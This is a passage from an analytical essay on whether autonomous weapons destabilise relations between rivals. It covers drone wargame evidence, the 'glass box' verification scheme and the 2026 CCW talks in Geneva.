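Altmann and Sauer have a good reply to Horowitz's argument about confidence. If the possibility of a disarming strike makes governments nervous, AWS would weaken the condition he relies on to keep states cautious. He acknowledges that better tracking could push nuclear powers to strike first in a crisis. His argument is more reassuring about countries with large, well-hidden arsenals than about those with small ones.

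He also says that militaries have only begun to use AI in nuclear systems, and that the evidence does not support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability. That is a fair objection both to Altmann and Sauer's firmer predictions and to the claim that AWS won't cause instability.

### Does technology cause escalation?

The Cold War offers some indirect evidence. Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks*, examined three cases from the period to see whether new technology had driven escalation that states could otherwise have avoided. She found that it more often served as an intervening variable, a step between a cause and its effect. The technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient.

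One of her cases is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that threatened massive nuclear retaliation. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* recounts her finding that NATO adopted it while the technology to carry it out was still rudimentary. By the time the technology had caught up, policymakers had grown more cautious. If technology drove escalation, the threats should have grown as the technology improved. South Asian Voices adds the example of India, which carried out airstrikes in Pakistan in 2019 without the advanced Rafale fighter, though its prime minister later said he had missed having it.

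In both examples, leaders escalated, or threatened to, on purpose. The examples are weaker evidence about a clash that nobody ordered, such as the one between swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe, although governments would still have chosen to send the swarms so close together. Talmadge also allows that technology can matter more in inadvertent escalation, especially if it makes leaders think that whoever moves first will win. Her conclusion does not count against arms control, because banning a weapon prevents any escalation that cannot happen without it, even though the motive is political.

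In Leys's five hypothetical crises, autonomous weapons could have both stabilising and destabilising effects. Leaders could back down by claiming a malfunction, and autonomous patrols over disputed territory might make crises "more likely but less dangerous". But replacing American troops abroad with robots could weaken promises to allies, cheaper intervention could tempt leaders to use force, and armed submersibles that nobody can recall could wreck a ceasefire.

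### Would states let software fire first?

The clash between swarms requires governments to let software fire at signs of an attack. Horowitz doubts that they would take that risk with the systems that matter most, because "militaries want their systems to work". Militaries test weapons strictly, and AI is hard to validate, which is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Political leaders also want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Horowitz also lists China, Britain and France, but not Russia, as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

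Most of this argument concerns nuclear weapons and the systems that warn of nuclear attack, where a single mistake could be catastrophic. It is weaker for a few hundred drones guarding an aircraft carrier. A navy also needs those drones to be effective, and they can't guard the carrier if an enemy destroys them while they wait for permission to act. The US Navy already accepts this reasoning for its Close-In Weapon System.

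Testing also has limits. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable AWS would be vulnerable to an enemy system that adapts, so a military that wants to win has to accept some unpredictability.

Altmann and Sauer could reply that one state willing to hand power to machines may be enough. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and may come to prefer robotic forces that a few loyalists can run from a central post, even though autocrats at first seem unlikely to give up control. Such a state could be the competitor that Robert Work worried about. The doubters are persuasive about nuclear launch decisions, but their case is much weaker for conventional weapons that must defend themselves within seconds.

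### Can a clash of seconds become a war?

Even if two swarms destroyed each other by mistake, their governments would not automatically be at war. Software can choose a target almost instantly, but it doesn't make a missile fly faster or get an army to the border any sooner.

How much autonomy speeds up an attack depends on the distance between the two sides. In a hypothetical case, two swarms are 200 metres apart and their drones fly at 40 metres a second, so an attack takes 5 seconds to arrive. If a person needs a minute to approve it, leaving the decision to software cuts the total time from 65 seconds to 5, or by 92 per cent. For a missile with a flight time of 20 minutes, saving the same minute cuts the total from 21 minutes to 20, or by less than 5 per cent. For a fleet three days away, it makes almost no difference. Autonomy therefore makes fighting at close range much faster, but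 a large war still takes time, which leaders can use to telephone each other.

Horowitz adds that nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat, so a fast defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, since an attack on one could then damage the other.

AI can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 10 minutes to arrive and officers need 4 to recognise the launch, their leaders have 6 minutes left. Software that recognised it in 1 minute would leave them 9. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that autonomous systems could provide more time in a nuclear crisis if militaries used them properly, but warned that machine speed and excessive trust in automation could cause unintended escalation. The extra time comes from faster sensors and warning systems,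 so it does not justify AWS, which leave leaders less time by speeding up attacks.

In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, leaders still decide whether to go to war, but only after a battle they did not choose. Their argument does not require the whole war to take place in seconds, because a brief clash can make a slow war more likely. If fear of a quick defeat has already led a government to adopt launch on warning, as Horowitz thinks possible, its leaders may have only minutes to work out what happened. The distinction between the speed of a battle and the speed of a war makes an instant war implausible, but it does not rule out a slower war that begins this way.

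### More force, or milder retaliation?

Altmann and Sauer wrote that unmanned systems had already made governments more willing to use force, and that wargames had recently "confirmed" this. They cited *Game of Drones*, a report on a two-day game that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran in October 2015. Experts from the military, universities, the media and elsewhere formed four teams of six to eight people. Two teams played major powers, one a minor power and one an armed group. Each team faced every other team in two scenarios, for a total of 12. The teams could choose between drones and traditional forces, and control officers decided what happened after each move.

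The players often used drones where they might not have risked a pilot, such as over enemy territory or in conflicts with little political support at home. The armed group hid commercial drones loaded with explosives and launched them later, nearly ten years before Ukraine attacked Russian bombers in a similar way. CNAS concluded that drones lowered the threshold for military action in some circumstances.

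"Confirmed" is too strong. No team played the same scenarios without drones, so what players would otherwise have done is partly guesswork. The game also produced evidence for the other side, because states readily shot down drones that entered their territory, and doing so "risked little in the way of backlash".

The political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested that second finding with a proper comparison. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. The games took place in autumn 2017 at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*, not the CNAS report of the same title). All the teams read that the fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, and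 the other three that it was an MC-12 aeroplane whose crew of four had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

| Team's response | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Proposed only non-violent responses, such as protests or shows of force | 4 | 0 |

The teams that had lost a drone still responded. One wanted to send fighter escorts with future flights and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. But the teams joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the other games the players spoke more angrily, and two of the three teams planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

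Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance (about 3 per cent) that the three teams proposing strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. The games could not show whether the deaths or the type of aircraft mattered more, because every loss of a crewed aircraft also involved deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore gave 158 American officers a similar scenario in a survey experiment, which also varied whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

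Real incidents fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been on board.

However, Lin-Greenberg used another wargame to show that leaders who expect little retaliation may be readier to shoot down a rival's drones. According to Vercesi (2026), he now argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones help leaders keep incidents under control but also tempt them into more confrontations, making conflicts more frequent and generally less intense. Altmann and Sauer are right that unmanned weapons can make force easier to use, but each incident may also be less dangerous, as the doubters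 argue.

Whether drones raise the overall danger depends on how much they increase the number of incidents and how much they reduce the chance that each one leads to war. Suppose rivals have 10 incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. That makes 0.2 expected wars a year. If drones cut the chance per incident to 0.4 per cent, the danger rises only if there are more than 50 incidents a year. These numbers are invented, and neither set of wargames measured the real ones.

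Neither study tested weapons that act without an operator. CNAS limited its players to existing technology, and Lin-Greenberg's drone was an unarmed, remotely piloted aircraft. The drone was also the target of an attack, and its loss provoked little anger because no American died. An AWS that fired by mistake, however, could kill people on the other side. Their government would then be in the position of the three teams that had lost a crew, all of which proposed strikes. Tension also rose sharply in RAND's wargame once people died. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found should therefore hold best when machines destroy only other machines, but Altmann and Sauer expect AWS to attack inhabited vehicles and buildings as well.

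## Whether a ban would help and could be checked

Altmann and Sauer wanted states to adopt a legally binding, multilateral ban on deploying and using AWS before anyone fielded them. Agreeing on limits before a weapon comes into wide use is called preventive arms control. The ban could become the sixth protocol to the CCW, whose five existing protocols each cover a particular kind of weapon.

Altmann and Sauer wanted to prohibit a military practice, not the technology behind it, because AI and robotics have so many civilian uses, such as self-driving cars, that banning them would be futile and harmful. The ban would not require inspectors to count weapons, as Cold War treaties did with missiles. Armed forces could keep their remotely controlled drones as long as a person chose what to attack. In a footnote, they added that there are good arguments for also covering development, testing and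 police use.

Their model was the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which protects soldiers' eyes without restricting other military and civilian lasers. It shows that states can ban one use of a technology in advance. But blinding lasers had little military value, so states gave up little. Sauer acknowledged in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that the perceived military value of autonomy is exceptionally high. The laser protocol also has no compliance measures, although states regularly respect it, according to Gubrud and Altmann in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Trust may be enough when cheating brings almost no advantage, but cheating on a ban on AWS could bring a large one if Altmann and Sauer are right about the value of speed.

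In 2017 Altmann and Sauer had some grounds for hope. No member of the CCW had argued unambiguously for deploying AWS, and states were not yet clearly divided into those that had them and those that did not. The heads of 116 AI and robotics companies had just urged the UN to do more, and Google had said it was not interested in military robots. Industry has since become a less reliable ally. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

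If both sides obeyed a ban, it would largely prevent the clash between swarms, because a swarm that mistook a glint of sunlight for an attack could not fire until a person decided to. It would do less to protect nuclear forces. Pilots flew the drones Ukraine sent against Russian bombers in 2025, so the ban would have allowed that attack. But it would limit the size of such attacks, because a state would need enough people to choose all the targets.

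### Alternatives to a ban

Altmann and Sauer considered a moratorium on developing and deploying AWS, which would give states time to study the risks and benefits. They thought it unlikely and unwise, because the technology has so many civilian uses that a state could easily break the agreement. A state could break a ban just as easily, but they answer that states might expect enough advantages from a ban to spend money on verifying it.

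They also considered a non-binding code of conduct, combined with stricter national reviews of new weapons. An addition to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its members to check whether a new weapon would be legal, but few do so and none has to share the results. The larger problem is that a legal weapon can still be destabilising. For example, a swarm that never harmed a civilian could mistake sunlight for a rocket. In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, but Altmann (2024) says in *Verification Is Possible* that these will not limit the dangers.

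An anonymous reviewer suggested that the major powers and the leading developers of AWS agree to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. Altmann and Sauer replied that no state with AWS was likely to accept such a large loss of military capability, and that the agreement would not address concerns about humanitarian law.

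Their point about capability applies even more strongly to their own proposal. A state that refuses to keep its autonomous swarms away from a rival's missiles will hardly agree to have no swarms at all. Their point about humanitarian law is sounder, but it has little to do with strategic stability. The deal addresses the dangers in their article more directly than either of the other alternatives.

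### How the glass box would work

A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and the difference may be one checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even if a state allowed this, it could change the software within minutes after the inspectors left. Altmann and Sauer therefore propose checking after an attack whether a person ordered it.

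They rely on the "glass box" that Gubrud and Altmann sketched in 2013. It is a tamper-resistant recorder which, unlike a black box, has hardware and software that anyone can examine. The procedure has six steps:

1. When an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control station saves the data on the operator's screen, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
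2. A computer turns this record into a short code called a cryptographic hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The glass box at the control station stores the code and the time of the order.
4. A glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores its time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the control station's code, which shows that the two were in contact.
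5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes. The state keeps the records themselves.
6. If someone suspects a violation, the organisation asks the state for the record and computes the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

Suppose the control station's box recorded an order at 14:03:10 and the drone's box recorded a shot at 14:03:12. The order could have caused the shot. If the drone had fired at 14:03:08, or without an order, the state would have to explain why.

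Altmann added in 2024 that the organisation would wait until a record no longer had any military use, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. It could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those involving a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. The scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of ways to cheat.

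A state could cheat by recording something false in the first place. A matching hash proves that the record has not changed, but not that it was true when the computer made it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult. A state could also have an operator approve whatever the software suggested. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid this by requiring the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. The video might expose an operator who approved forty targets in a minute, but it would be less likely to expose one who paused for ten seconds before each click.

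Random checks would catch repeated cheating more easily than a single violation. If inspectors examined 5 per cent of attacks and could always recognise a false record, a state that cheated in 50 attacks would have a 92 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.95^50). A state that cheated only once, in the opening attack of a war, would have a 5 per cent chance unless something else raised suspicion.

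Jamming creates the opposite problem, because it could make a legal attack look like a violation. The boxes need a radio link to exchange codes, and drones at the front in Ukraine often lose theirs. If jamming cut the link just after an operator had chosen a target, the drone might never receive the code. A treaty would need a rule for such cases, but a state could use a lenient rule to excuse missing codes.

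### If a rival switches to autonomous mode

The glass box is least useful in the crises that Altmann and Sauer fear most. If two states signed the ban and then moved remotely controlled swarms close to each other, each would know that the other could make its swarm autonomous by changing the software. An inspection might prove that a state had done so, but only months after a battle that lasted seconds. A government that expects its rival to switch has a reason to switch first, much as each state in the two-state example delegates because it fears that the other will.

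Gubrud and Altmann offer a partial answer. They accept that switching a weapon to autonomous mode could be as simple as installing new software, but argue that militarily effective AWS would need extensive development and testing in that mode, which a state would struggle to hide on a large scale. Without such testing, a government would not know whether its swarm would work, and might not want to try it for the first time in a crisis. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they add that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any violation big enough to pose a significant strategic threat.

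This answer was stronger in 2013 than it is now. Armies can legally practise much of what an autonomous attack requires, including coordinated flight and machine vision that guides a drone to a target a person has chosen. They can also test software in simulations, which inspectors and satellites cannot see. A state might still hesitate to trust an untested swarm, but its rival would be taking a risk by relying on that hesitation.

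Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for weapons that attack people and "nonstrategic military targets", but say that strategic issues may need stronger ones. Swarms that could threaten a rival's nuclear forces are a strategic issue, so the glass box alone cannot be relied on to verify the part of the ban that matters most to Altmann and Sauer's argument. It is better suited to deterring the routine use of AWS in a long war, where there would be many attacks to check.

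A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and missile mounts. Altmann thinks such a ban would be the best solution but comes too late, since about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

Keeping swarms apart might help more than keeping records. If two swarms stay 5 kilometres apart, drones that fly at 40 metres a second need 125 seconds to cross the gap, which gives an officer time to look at a screen and call the other side. Each state can also observe whether its rival is keeping its distance, without inspecting software.

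### Settling for less than a ban

Horowitz, who doubts that AWS must be destabilising, favours confidence-building measures of this kind, including an "autonomous incidents agreement". A 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how one might work. It required their warships to avoid collisions and not to aim guns or missiles at each other in mock attacks, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss incidents. Rivals with AWS could agree on minimum distances, warn each other of exercises and use a hotline to report malfunctions.

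Such an agreement could make an accidental clash less likely, and it would be easier for the major powers to accept because no one would have to give up a weapon. But it would not slow an arms race, and a government planning a surprise attack would ignore it. Altmann also sees a role for confidence-building before there is a treaty. States could voluntarily give the hashes of their attack records to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording was genuine.

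Even if Altmann and Sauer are right about the danger, there is a good case for a compromise short of a full ban. Their argument concerns rivals armed with autonomous weapons, so a ban that those rivals refuse to join would do little for stability. Governments that see a military advantage in speed are unlikely to give it up while they can't tell whether others are cheating. They might agree sooner to limits on particular deployments or targets.

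Campaigners have done little to persuade these governments. Like the earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, theirs has relied mainly on humanitarian law and ethics. Those arguments put the issue on the UN's agenda and won over many states, but they gave military planners few reasons to think AWS would make their own countries less safe. Altmann and Sauer give such reasons, which do not depend on whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian.

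Sauer had changed his approach by 2021. He preferred the word "regulation" to "ban" and called for a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Under this duty, a person must knowingly control the selection and attack of targets. He argued that trying to define a separate class of autonomous weapons had been a mistake, because almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions. He focused instead on whether a person or a machine performs each step of an attack, from finding the target to hitting it.

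On this approach, the control required can vary with the context. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city. Altmann now also describes the ban as a duty of human control that would apply "in a differentiated way", though he still wants a binding prohibition of AWS. A flexible rule avoids many arguments about definitions, but it is harder to verify. A glass box can show that an operator pressed a button, but inspectors would also have to decide whether that was enough control in the circumstances.

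### From 19 governments to the Geneva decision

In April 2017, 19 governments supported a ban, including Mexico, Egypt and the Holy See. Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state among the 19. By April 2024, according to Altmann, more than 100 states had called for a legally binding instrument and 10 opposed one. The two figures measure different things, because such an instrument could restrict AWS without banning them altogether.

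In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and a year later more than 70 supported this, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the group's final report incomplete but good enough to start negotiations.

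The report describes a lethal AWS as weapons and other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target without an operator's involvement, "in a way that results in loss of life". EJIL: Talk! points out that this wording depends on what a system can do, so it might cover individual sensors and computers in a network merely because they could contribute to an attack. Read literally, it might also cover a remotely controlled drone with an unused autonomous mode. The glass box could not verify a ban on such a drone, because it records only what weapons do and the autonomous mode would be unused.

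Because the wording refers to loss of life, it might not cover a drone that could attack only other drones. Yet Altmann and Sauer think an accidental war could begin with a battle between two uncrewed swarms.

Proposals from humanitarian organisations leave a similar gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants states to prohibit AWS that target people directly and to allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. That would protect civilians, but missile launchers and nuclear submarines are military by nature, so states could still build autonomous weapons to attack them.

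The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating new rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement.

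Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

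The members agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. Russia argued in 2019 that existing law was sufficient. The United States and Russia want more freedom to develop such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement".

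The members' agreement to produce a text falls well short of the binding ban that Altmann and Sauer proposed, since the text might be another code of conduct. They also wanted a ban before anyone used AWS, but on the available evidence Ukraine and Russia have already used them. Altmann wrote in 2024 that a preventive ban was still possible but that the opportunity might disappear within a few years. It has not disappeared entirely, since no army is known to use AWS on a large scale.

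Some observers and former military officials think willing states should consider negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, so that no opponent could veto it. Such a treaty could establish a norm and bind its members. But if the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, it would not directly restrain some of the states most likely to field AWS against each other.

An agreement between rivals might do more for stability, even if it covered less. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither wording makes clear whether a person must choose each target. An officer who sends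 an autonomous swarm into an area is involved in the decision to attack but does not control what the swarm hits.
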